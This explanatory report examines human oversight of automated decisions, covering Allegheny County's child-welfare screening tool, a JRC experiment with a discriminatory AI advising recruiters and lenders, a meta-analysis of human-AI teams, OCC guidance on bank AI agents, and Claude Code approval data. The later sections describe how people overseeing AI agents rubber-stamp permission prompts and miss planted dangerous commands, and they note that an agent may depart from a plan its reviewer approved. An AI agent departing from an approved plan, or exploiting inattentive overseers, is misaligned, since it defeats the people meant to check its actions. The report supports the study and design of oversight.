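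The first version predicted whether somebody would report each child again and whether the child would enter foster care. It displayed the highest score of any child in the report. The county later removed the prediction about repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in Allegheny County. A caseworker takes the call, gathers information, assesses the risk to the child and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then reads the whole report, including the score, and makes the final decision. This order probably helps because the caseworker already has an opinion to compare with the score.

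In the first version, a foster care score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" label. Despite the name, a supervisor could override it if they documented their reasons. The county now calls this the "high-risk protocol" and also has a "low-risk protocol", which sets the default to no investigation. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly influence their conclusions about a family.

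Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors rejected the mandatory label for 21% of the children who had it. The figure is about a quarter in research the county cites, and the study described next implies about a third. The studies covered different periods and counted cases differently, but even the lowest figure is more than 20 times the Polish rate.

### What staff did when the scores were wrong

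For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault distorted some scores. Database queries wrongly returned zeros for certain inputs, so the tool could miss part of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study how staff responded to wrong scores, since showing them wrong scores deliberately would have been unethical. They recalculated the score each report should have received and compared it with the one shown on screen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015, before the launch, to December 2017.

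The tool did influence which reports staff investigated. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory screen-in, the share rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff were also good at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigators' decisions support these choices. Among the families they visited in this group, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

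Staff were less successful when a score was too high. In most score bands, they investigated overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. In the top band, they investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label but 57% of those that had it by mistake, which suggests that supervisors could recognise some false labels. Some of the families investigated after a false label may have needed an investigation for other reasons.

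This is good evidence that staff did not blindly follow the score, because it comes from trained people making real decisions. However, the recalculated score shows only what the model would have predicted with the right data, not whether a child was in danger. Most of the errors were also small. More importantly, this fault was unusually easy to work around because staff could still look up the correct records. If a model had the right data but gave it the wrong weight, staff could not find the error by checking the records.

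### Did staff reduce racial disparities?

Cheng and colleagues compared what staff did with what would have happened if the county had automated the decision. Under their hypothetical policy, the county would have investigated every report with a score of 15 or more and no others. They applied this policy to reports from August 2016 to May 2018, using corrected scores, and measured the difference between the share of Black children and the share of white children whom the county would have investigated.

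In April 2022, the county told the team that some of the data contained errors, such as several identification numbers for the same child, and sent a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table shows the share of children investigated under each arrangement.

| Who decides | Original data: Black / white (gap) | New data: Black / white (gap) |
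|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% / 41.2% (11.3 points) | 50.5% / 42.7% (7.8 points) |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% / 51.0% (20.0 points) | 67.9% / 50.0% (17.9 points) |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% / 52.8% (9.0 points) | 50.2% / 43.1% (7.1 points) |

The main finding still held, since the gap was more than ten points smaller with staff involved than under the automated policy. A threshold of 15 produced one of the largest gaps for the tool alone, but Cheng and colleagues found that the gap was smaller with staff at every threshold they tried from 10 upwards. In the new data, however, the gap after the tool's launch was only slightly smaller than before it. This suggests that staff did more to stop the tool from widening the disparity than to reduce the existing one.

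A second finding, that the tool alone was more accurate than staff, did not hold in the new data. The tool had led by 51.0% to 46.5% in the original data, but staff were slightly ahead in the new data, at 50.4% against 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that these analyses could not establish which was more accurate. Part of the difficulty is that investigating a case makes a child more likely to enter foster care, which is the outcome used to judge the investigation. Staff also consider immediate safety, while the tool predicts events up to two years away.

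To find out why staff disagreed with the tool, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. Six of the caseworkers and three of the supervisors thought that the tool overestimated the risk for families with a long history of contact with public services and underestimated it for families without one. Black families have more such contact on average, so correcting for these errors could narrow the gap even if staff did not intend to narrow it. The explanation is reasonable, but the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, when staff were using a later version of the tool.

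Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison with automation is "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared 79,725 reports from before and after the launch and found that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations, which had been 10.9 percentage points, by 3.3 points. The effect was strongest among reports with the highest scores, where investigation is usually the default and the gap fell by 6 points, or 65%. The gap across all scores later widened again.

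Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that designed the tool, so they had an interest in a favourable result. A Stanford team commissioned by the county estimated that the investigation gap fell by 32%, but Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) does not mark this result as statistically significant. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change. *Better Together? (2025)*, a field experiment in child protection outside the county, offers somewhat stronger support. It found that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations, although mainly among low-risk children.

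The objection is a fair one to the county's decision to introduce the tool, but it is weaker when assessing what human oversight contributes, because that requires an estimate of what would happen without the overseers. The two results are also compatible, since staff may have made fairer decisions than the tool would have alone, and the tool may have made staff more consistent than before.

The results cast some doubt on the idea that overriding should always be as easy as possible. Staff need a supervisor's approval to reject the default for high scores, and this default may have reduced bias among them. But needing approval may also have discouraged them from rejecting false labels. An organisation that wants to set such a default should therefore check how often the default is wrong.

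### Why the power was more useful in Allegheny

The two services differ in many ways, and no study has compared them directly. Four differences in working conditions probably explain much of the contrast.

Staff in Allegheny had much information besides the score. In one case that Cheng and colleagues observed, a family scored 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in an investigation. In another, the tool labelled a girl low-risk although her mother was allegedly withholding her prescribed mental health medicine. The caseworker wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and somebody had made a similar one before.

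The Polish clerks also had information that the software lacked, since an interview can reveal much more than the answers to 24 questions. So information cannot be the whole explanation, and staff also need a reason to look for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing staff only a score in Allegheny may even have helped, because with a summary of the family's history they could have decided not to check the records themselves.

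Staff with more information may still use the score poorly. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and seldom changed a decision to match the score. When their decision and the score differed, they said this was because the algorithm relied too much on historical data and lacked context. This may be true in a given case, but caseworkers can also use it to justify a decision they have already made.

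Time is a likelier explanation for the difference. Allegheny's intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day. If the nine caseworkers interviewed had shared them all, each would have had nearly an hour per decision in an eight-hour shift. This is a rough estimate, because staffing varies and some reports take much longer than others. Still, Cheng and colleagues saw caseworkers look up family histories and discuss difficult reports with coworkers. Lack of time made such checking much harder for the Polish clerks.

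The two services also differed in what disagreeing with the software required of staff. A Polish clerk could accept the software's category without explanation but might have to defend a change, so accepting was safer even for a clerk who had doubts. In Allegheny County, a supervisor reviewed every report and most scores came with no default decision, so disagreeing with a score took a caseworker little more work than agreeing with it.

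The county did not remove this pressure entirely. It acknowledged in its 2024 review of the research that some staff felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it. A job centre or child-welfare office could reduce the difference in work between accepting and overriding a recommendation by asking staff for a short reason for every override and for a random sample of accepted recommendations.

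Experience probably mattered too. The staff in the Allegheny fault study had learned to assess reports before the tool existed. Poland introduced the three categories with the software, so no clerk had practised assigning them without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch in Allegheny would do as well as their predecessors. If not, the quality of oversight could decline as experienced staff leave, even though the rules stay the same.

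The next table compares these conditions with two NIST outcomes, MAP 3.4 on operators' proficiency and MAP 3.5 on oversight processes, and with the questions in the EU pilot list and ALTAI.

| Condition | Poland | Allegheny | MAP 3.4 and MAP 3.5 | EU oversight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information besides the score | The interview | The call, the county's records and colleagues | Not mentioned | The pilot list asked about tools for intervening; ALTAI does not |
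| Experience | None in assigning categories without the software | Staff had assessed reports without the tool | MAP 3.4 covers proficiency | ALTAI asks about training in oversight |
| Time per case | Little | Often enough to check records | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Justification | A clerk might have to defend a change | A supervisor had to document the rejection of a mandatory label | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

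The texts cover experience best, although a training course may not replace years of making decisions without the software. They omit time and the burden of justifying an override, which are probably the most important conditions in the Polish case. Like the triage hospital, the ministry could have responded reasonably to MAP 3.4, MAP 3.5 and ALTAI's questions on training and the form of oversight, even though clerks changed fewer than one category in 100. A serious assessment under MAP 3.5 would probably have uncovered the problem, but the ministry could have limited the assessment to whether clerks followed its own policy.

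MAP 3.4, MAP 3.5 and the EU questions don't mention telling overseers how their decisions turned out. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that before Allegheny County introduced its tool, screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had assessed, so they had little opportunity to improve. The tool is still in use, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. In 2024, the county said it would give staff feedback on when their overrides improve or weaken decisions. This feedback would be especially useful for newer staff, who have never had to assess a report without a score.

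## An experiment with recruiters and lenders

The Allegheny fault study depended on an accident, but in an experiment researchers can give people flawed advice on purpose, at much lower risk. In 2023, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, gave recruiters and lenders advice from an AI system that favoured men and Germans, and warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that these professionals followed the advice as often as others followed advice from a system designed to be fair.

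### How the experiment worked

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure, so in February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to do two tasks. In the first, which stood in for a job, applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could. In the second, which stood in for a loan, applicants decided how much of 300 points, if any, they would repay if a lender gave them 100 points that grew to 300. On average, applicants solved 61 sums and chose to repay 108 points.

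The team then trained a fair and a discriminatory model for each task to predict who would do well. The fair models used age, education, income and an "interview" score based on questions about motivation and self-confidence. The discriminatory models also used gender and nationality, giving a lot of weight to being male and a little to being German. The discriminatory models were more accurate, at about 91% compared with 85%, but the researchers did not test any of the models on a separate group of applicants, so these figures may be too high.

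That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, divided about evenly between the two countries and sectors, took part online. About 79% had at least three years' experience in their field. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of them, 460 decided without AI, 474 had advice from a fair system and 477 had advice from a discriminatory one. The advice was a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant.

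Before they started, the professionals stated which characteristics mattered to them and what kind of applicant they preferred. The researchers explained whether the AI took gender and nationality into account, told the professionals that they were free to ignore its grades, and checked that they understood. The applicants were real and received money from the exercise only if somebody chose them. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who performed well.

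### Professionals ignored good advice too

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Choosing at random would have given 50%. The table shows how well the chosen applicants performed on average and how well the AI's preferred applicants would have done.

| Who chooses | Points repaid per loan | Correct sums per person hired |
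|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Professionals with the discriminatory AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| The fair AI's recommendations | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| The discriminatory AI's recommendations | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and the AI's advice did not improve their results. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter conference paper on the same study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to algorithm aversion, the distrust of good advice that NIST also warns about. Article 14 of the EU AI Act names only the opposite problem, automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine its legal implications in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. A provider that guarded only against automation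 bias would have missed the distrust found in this experiment.

Overriding 45% of the AI's strongest recommendations is not necessarily careful oversight, though it may look that way, especially next to the Polish clerks' record. Suppose a lender's software chooses between two applicants in each of 100 cases and gets 20 wrong. A loan officer who overrides 45% of its choices at random will, on average, correct nine of the 20 errors but reverse 36 of the 80 good choices, leaving the lender with 47 wrong decisions instead of 20.

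An organisation therefore needs to know both its catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that overseers override) and its false override rate (the share of correct ones they override). The JRC team has published its data, so other researchers could probably calculate both rates for this experiment.

### What happened to women and Italians

The professionals also discriminated when they worked without AI. Only 17% said an applicant's gender was irrelevant to them, and only 10% said the same of nationality. In the group without AI, professionals chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time, even though 51% of the whole sample had said they preferred men. The bias toward women came from the recruiters, and the bankers did not discriminate by gender.

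With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. The discriminatory AI also moved choices towards men, but the team's two publications differ on how far. The conference paper states that the AI produced discrimination against women. The full report, which has the more detailed analysis, makes a narrower and safer claim. It finds this reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female ones, while the sample as a whole discriminated less against men. An auditor who compared only the shares of men and women chosen might have concluded that the discriminatory AI made the choices more balanced, because its bias partly offset the professionals' own.

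The results for nationality were clearer. Professionals using the discriminatory AI were less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI ignored nationality, but German professionals who used it still favoured German applicants.

Whether the professionals reduced or increased discrimination therefore depended on the AI they were overseeing. With the fair AI, German professionals reintroduced a bias that the system did not have. With the discriminatory AI, they followed so little of the advice that their choices reflected only part of its bias. Women would probably have done much worse if that AI had made the decisions alone. But the professionals did not single out the discriminatory part of the advice, so they also lost the benefit of the AI's useful predictions.

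The researchers also examined whether accurate, fair advice could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. For example, a recruiter might hire a man over a woman unless she is at least two points better. If her true score is 7 and his is 6, a recruiter with accurate advice sees the one-point gap and hires the man. Without the advice, the recruiter might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment gave no sign of this effect. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

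Afterwards, professionals rated the fair and discriminatory systems as equally fair, despite the explanation they had received. Their self-reported reliance on the AI was also not significantly related to how often they followed it. Overseers may therefore not know whether they rely too heavily on a system, which is a problem for any assessment that asks them.

### What the interviews and workshops added

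Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, seven of whom also joined group workshops. The researchers used ALTAI as a starting point for sorting the answers into themes.

Many interviewees put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Others said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. Most did not know whether their employer had an organised way to prevent discrimination, particularly by AI. The experiment did not include an employer's instructions, so it can't show how much they would change decisions. Thirteen volunteers are also too few to represent the profession, but their answers suggest that a bank's targets could undermine its oversight policy.

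Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. They believed that people were better at judging "soft" qualities and at seeing how an applicant's characteristics fit together, and several doubted that AI could do the latter. The researchers admit that their display encouraged this doubt. It was meant to help overseers understand the system, but it graded each characteristic separately, which made a complex model look like a simple sum.

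After further workshops with AI fairness experts and European Commission policymakers, the team recommended that organisations:

- give overseers guidelines on when to override, and train them to recognise bias;
- record the reasons for overrides and review them for discrimination;
- monitor the final decisions for bias, as well as the AI's recommendations;
- let overseers report problems to developers.

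The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the JRC unit that ran the study, also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases.

The experiment tested none of these measures. Monitoring final decisions has the best support, because a test of the fair AI alone would have missed the German professionals' preference for Germans. Requiring reasons only for overrides is riskier because it could discourage overrides, as may have happened in Poland.

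### How this compares with what the frameworks ask for

A company with the same arrangement could give good answers to most of the frameworks' questions. The professionals made every decision themselves, which is HITL even in the strictest sense. They knew whether the system took gender and nationality into account, as MAP 2.2 on knowledge limits would suggest, and they could see a grade for each characteristic. They could override any recommendation without asking permission or giving a reason, which is more freedom than the triage nurse or the Polish clerks had. The main gap was training, as they received instructions and a short check of their understanding but no course in overseeing the system.

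The professionals' competence at this task is more doubtful than their CVs suggest. Recruiters have little reason to be good at predicting who can add up quickly, and these professionals did no better than chance without AI. An organisation could make the same mistake by treating a job title as proof that someone can judge a particular kind of output.

The professionals also had no information about the applicants beyond what the AI had. Unlike Allegheny's staff, they had no records to check, only six characteristics and a set of grades. Oversight is probably weakest in these conditions, so the results may have little relevance to a lender whose staff can telephone an applicant.

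The incentives were weak and favored following the discriminatory AI. Because it was more accurate, following all its recommendations would have earned a recruiter about 84 cents more and a banker about 43 cents more. Participants faced no penalty for discriminating, and rejected applicants could not complain. In a real company, the threat of a lawsuit might make staff more careful, but pressure to meet targets could make them less careful.

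The researchers also tested only one form of advice, in which professionals saw the grades and their explanation together before choosing. Asking people to state their preferences beforehand, and then showing them a summary, may have made them more likely to stick to those preferences. The professionals made each new choice without learning how the applicants they had already chosen had performed, so they could not discover that the AI was worth following.

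### Do people and AI do better together?

The JRC study is one experiment with an unusual task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, combines 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together.

To compare such different experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. A *g* of −0.23 means that the combination scored about a quarter of that spread below what it was compared with.

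| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

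AI therefore usually helped people, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain for creating content, such as text or images, could be due to chance because it is based on only 34 results. But the difference between creating content and making decisions was statistically significant, and most overseers review decisions.

The last two rows matter most for oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with two tasks from the same research team, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so their involvement made the AI's results worse. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, plausibly, that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

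As with the hotel reviews, the AI in the JRC experiment did better alone than with the professionals. Gaudeul and colleagues also say that studies usually find that access to AI advice does not improve people's decisions, but people in the meta-analysis did considerably better with AI. The JRC's professionals did unusually badly, perhaps because they ignored so much of the advice.

Average performance also doesn't fully measure an overseer's value. A triage nurse who unnecessarily raises the priority of ten patients may lower average accuracy but still be worth having if they notice one heart attack that the software missed. Vaccaro and colleagues used whatever each experiment measured, usually something like accuracy, which would not have captured this difference. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular workplace.

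### Would better models change the result?

The meta-analysis covers systems from 2023 and earlier, and the JRC used fairly simple statistical models trained in 2023, so neither study tested the models that organisations use in late 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that results differed with the type of AI and the year of publication, which is another reason not to apply their average to newer systems.

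Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from the meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes when people and AI work together. This is partly right, because as AI overtakes people at more tasks, more overseers will be in the position of the people reading hotel reviews, and may lower the quality of the AI's decisions. But the final decisions could still improve. If a new model spotted 95% of fake reviews and people using it reached 85%, they would lose ten percentage points compared with the AI alone, up from four with the old model, but would still make far fewer mistakes than the people who reached 69% with the old model.

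### What an organisation can conclude

People improved on the AI when they were good at the task, and even the JRC's professionals probably limited the harm from the discriminatory system, so neither study shows that human oversight is useless. The studies support the narrower conclusion that assigning a competent person with full power to override puts someone in a position to catch errors, but does not by itself show that they will.

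A bank that has appointed experienced loan officers and told them about the system's weaknesses can truthfully say that they are able to correct it. But the results of such arrangements vary so much that the bank needs evidence from its own staff, on its own kind of cases, before it can say that they do.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Telling overseers about a bias did not solve the problem in the JRC experiment. Replacing the biased model with a fair one worked better because it removed the gender bias, but German professionals still favoured Germans, and the advice became less accurate.

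Explanations are a popular remedy, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, offers a possible reason. Explanations were associated with gains over the better of human or AI alone when participants also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with losses when they didn't. The professionals in the JRC's experiment had explanations but no such feedback.

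This evidence is tentative because it compares different experiments, and those with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The reanalysis itself calls for experiments that directly vary the opportunity to learn. Still, the interpretation makes sense, because an overseer who never finds out when the AI was wrong cannot learn which explanations to distrust.

Another option is to divide the work so that the AI handles only the parts it does better. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was small (*g* = 0.22) and could easily be due to chance.

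Researchers could also use the JRC's design to test other remedies. To test delayed advice, they could show half the professionals the AI's grades only after they had made a provisional choice, much as caseworkers in Allegheny make a recommendation before running the tool. They could test training, or a requirement to justify choices to a manager, in the same way. In each case they would need to check whether professionals rejected more of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good.

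Feedback is harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have done so. It could have loan officers practise on old loans with known outcomes, and tell them the result after each decision. These loans would all have gone to applicants the lender accepted, so the exercise would teach officers more about spotting bad risks than about recognising applicants the software had wrongly rejected.

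## AI agents: bank supervision and coding assistants

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. The software in the Polish job centres, Allegheny County and the JRC experiment produced one category, score or set of grades at a time, and a person then decided what to do. An agent carries out a series of steps. According to Nannini and colleagues, it splits a goal into sub-tasks, calls other software to complete them, checks the results and changes its plan if something fails. A person may see only the initial request and the final result.

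The EU definition of HITL, the capability for human intervention "in every decision cycle of the system", is hard to apply when software takes forty steps to finish one job, because the expert group did not explain what a decision cycle is in that case. The meaning was clear enough for parking fines, where each fine was one decision.

### What counts as a decision cycle?

Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle the 200 card payment disputes it receives each day. For a typical dispute, the agent makes 40 tool calls, meaning single uses of other software. Of these, 36 only look up information, such as the payment, the shop's records and the customer's earlier disputes. The other four block the card, order a new one, refund $80 and email the customer.

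| If a decision cycle is... | A person approves... | Approvals per dispute | Approvals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call | Every lookup and every change | 40 | 8,000 |
| One action with an effect outside the agent | The block, the new card, the refund and the email | 4 | 800 |
| One dispute | The agent's plan before it starts | 1 | 200 |

The bank could describe any of these arrangements as HITL. It could also use the term if its staff had a pause button but approved nothing, since the 2019 definition requires only that someone be able to intervene. An organisation that documents its human-AI configuration under GOVERN 3.2 also has to choose the unit of work that a person checks, although NIST did not use the phrase "decision cycle".

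A reviewer who has to approve every tool call gives most of their attention to harmless lookups and can miss mistakes that only show up across several steps. For example, if a customer made two $80 payments to the same shop and the agent refunds the wrong one, each step looks reasonable on its own. A reviewer who instead approves the agent's plan sees the whole job, but may not learn that the agent later departed from the plan.

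The middle option is usually the best starting point. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls made by its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person who approved only irreversible actions would see eight prompts for every 1,000 tool calls. However, the estimate relies on an AI model's reading of each call, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so a bank's share of irreversible calls could be much higher. Reversibility is also an incomplete test, because a lookup that shows a customer's records to the wrong employee does harm that nobody can undo. The bank would do better to write its own list of actions that need approval.

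### A framework for bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026. The bulletin sets out a framework to help OCC examiners assess how banks use AI, or SI in the new federal vocabulary. It mainly covers generative AI and agents, because the OCC's existing principles on model risk already cover other models.

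The main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. This may mean tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. The OCC adds that technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

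The framework's definitions of HITL and HOTL are better than the EU group's. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), HITL generally means that a person reviews and approves an output or action before the bank uses or executes it. Being able to step in would not be enough. HOTL generally means active monitoring "with authority and practical ability to intervene". This closes a gap in the EU group's 2019 definition, which, once a system was in operation, mentioned only monitoring.

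"Practical ability" is the most useful phrase in the definitions because an employee may have full authority to stop the disputes agent but be unable to do so in time. For example, the agent might complete a refund within two seconds while the dashboard updates every hour. An examiner could check whether the employee can intervene in time by asking them to stop a test refund.

A bank may decide how much human involvement to require based on factors such as consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume. High volume could be a reason for less involvement or for more. A bank whose AI agents take 8,000 actions a day has a good reason not to have a person approve each one, but it also has more to lose from a fault that repeats 8,000 times.

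The OCC also included a method for sorting uses into risk tiers and definitions of the tiers, labelling both illustrative. The next table applies the framework's factors to three uses at an imaginary bank. The controls are examples, not the OCC's own tiers.

| Use | What could go wrong | Can the bank undo it? | A proportionate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advanced model drafts internal memos | A memo contains an error | Easily | The employee who asked for the draft checks it |
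| An agent settles card disputes, with refunds of up to $100 | Customers get wrong refunds or lose the use of a card | Mostly | Staff monitor the refunds and can pause the agent |
| A simple rules-based agent sends large transfers | Money goes to the wrong company | Often not | A person approves each transfer |

Under this principle, the OCC says a bank may base its risk classification partly on the degree of human oversight, which could weaken the system. The bank could place the transfers agent in a lower tier because an employee approves every transfer, and then use the lower tier to justify lighter testing. If the employee approves everything without looking, the bank loses the protection of both human review and fuller testing. The European Commission's draft guidelines rule out this reasoning under the AI Act, where adding a reviewer does not change a system's class. An examiner could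 avoid the problem by asking how the bank would classify the agent without the reviewer.

The framework also covers how banks should prepare for failures. Before deployment, a bank may document which actions an agent can take and which circumstances call for human review or suspension. For more consequential uses, the bank may test how it would detect a failure, suspend the agent and continue operating without it. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

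The framework groups its components under six pillars. One of them, assurance, covers evidence that controls continue to work. Human-in-the-loop (HITL) is one of these controls, so an examiner could reasonably ask whether the people who approve transfers notice wrong ones. However, the framework lists HITL and human-on-the-loop controls under the control and oversight pillars, not assurance, so the examiner would have to connect them to assurance.

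### A framework that banks don't have to follow

Nothing in the framework is enforceable, and most of its advice is phrased as what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI or risk management, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should adapt their work to the size and complexity of the bank and should not treat AI as a separate category of risk.

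The framework will probably influence banks anyway. Morrison Foerster points out that it shows what examiners may consider, and a bank that knows the questions has a reason to prepare answers. Examiners also have regular access to a bank's staff and records, so they have a better chance of finding out what overseers do than someone reading San José's or Microsoft's reports. But if a bank disagreed with an examiner about how closely to supervise an agent, it could correctly reply that the framework sets no standard. The examiner would have to rely on the bank's other legal obligations, which still apply when an agent does the work.

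The OCC took a similar position before it published the framework. In a spring 2026 report, it supported a "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI, with human oversight embedded in workflows, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The framework gives more detail on what this oversight could consist of, but the bank and the examiner decide how much is needed.

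### Is accountability a better tool?

Some financial regulators doubt that HITL deserves so much attention. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

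There is a good case for this view. The clerk who approves the disputes agent's refunds cannot slow the agent down, hire a colleague or change the software. A senior manager can do all three, and is more likely to if the regulator will hold them responsible for the losses. Holding the manager accountable also makes it harder to blame the clerk for a system the clerk did not choose. In the EU group's terms, this view relies more on human-in-command and less on HITL.

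The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* tests accountability by asking whether a bank could name the individual accountable for every AI agent in its critical business processes "without making a phone call first". A committee or department does not count. This is a much better check than asking whether the bank has a governance structure, though a name alone does not show that the person knows what the agent does.

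However, accountability mostly takes effect after an error, and a customer whose savings are being sent to the wrong account needs somebody to stop the transfer. The accountable executive also needs information about the agent's errors, some of which can come from reviewers. A sensible bank would therefore make one person accountable for the agent and let that person decide, with supporting evidence, which actions need approval.

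### What happens when people approve every action

Coding assistants offer the best public data on approvals because their developers can record every prompt and answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. By default, it originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This was HITL in the strict sense, with each action counted as one decision cycle. Users could also switch on automatic approval.

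Anthropic's February 2026 study found that people used automatic approval more as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

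The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who leaves an agent alone that long may return to find that it made a mistake in the first minute and based the rest of its work on it.

In August, Anthropic published less encouraging figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about commands. The company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

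The testers rejected the dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks any it classifies as risky. Auto mode blocked 89% of them.

Adding manual approval of each action to auto mode would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. If testers and auto mode had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode let through.

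Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. If the mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Have users stopped checking, or started monitoring?

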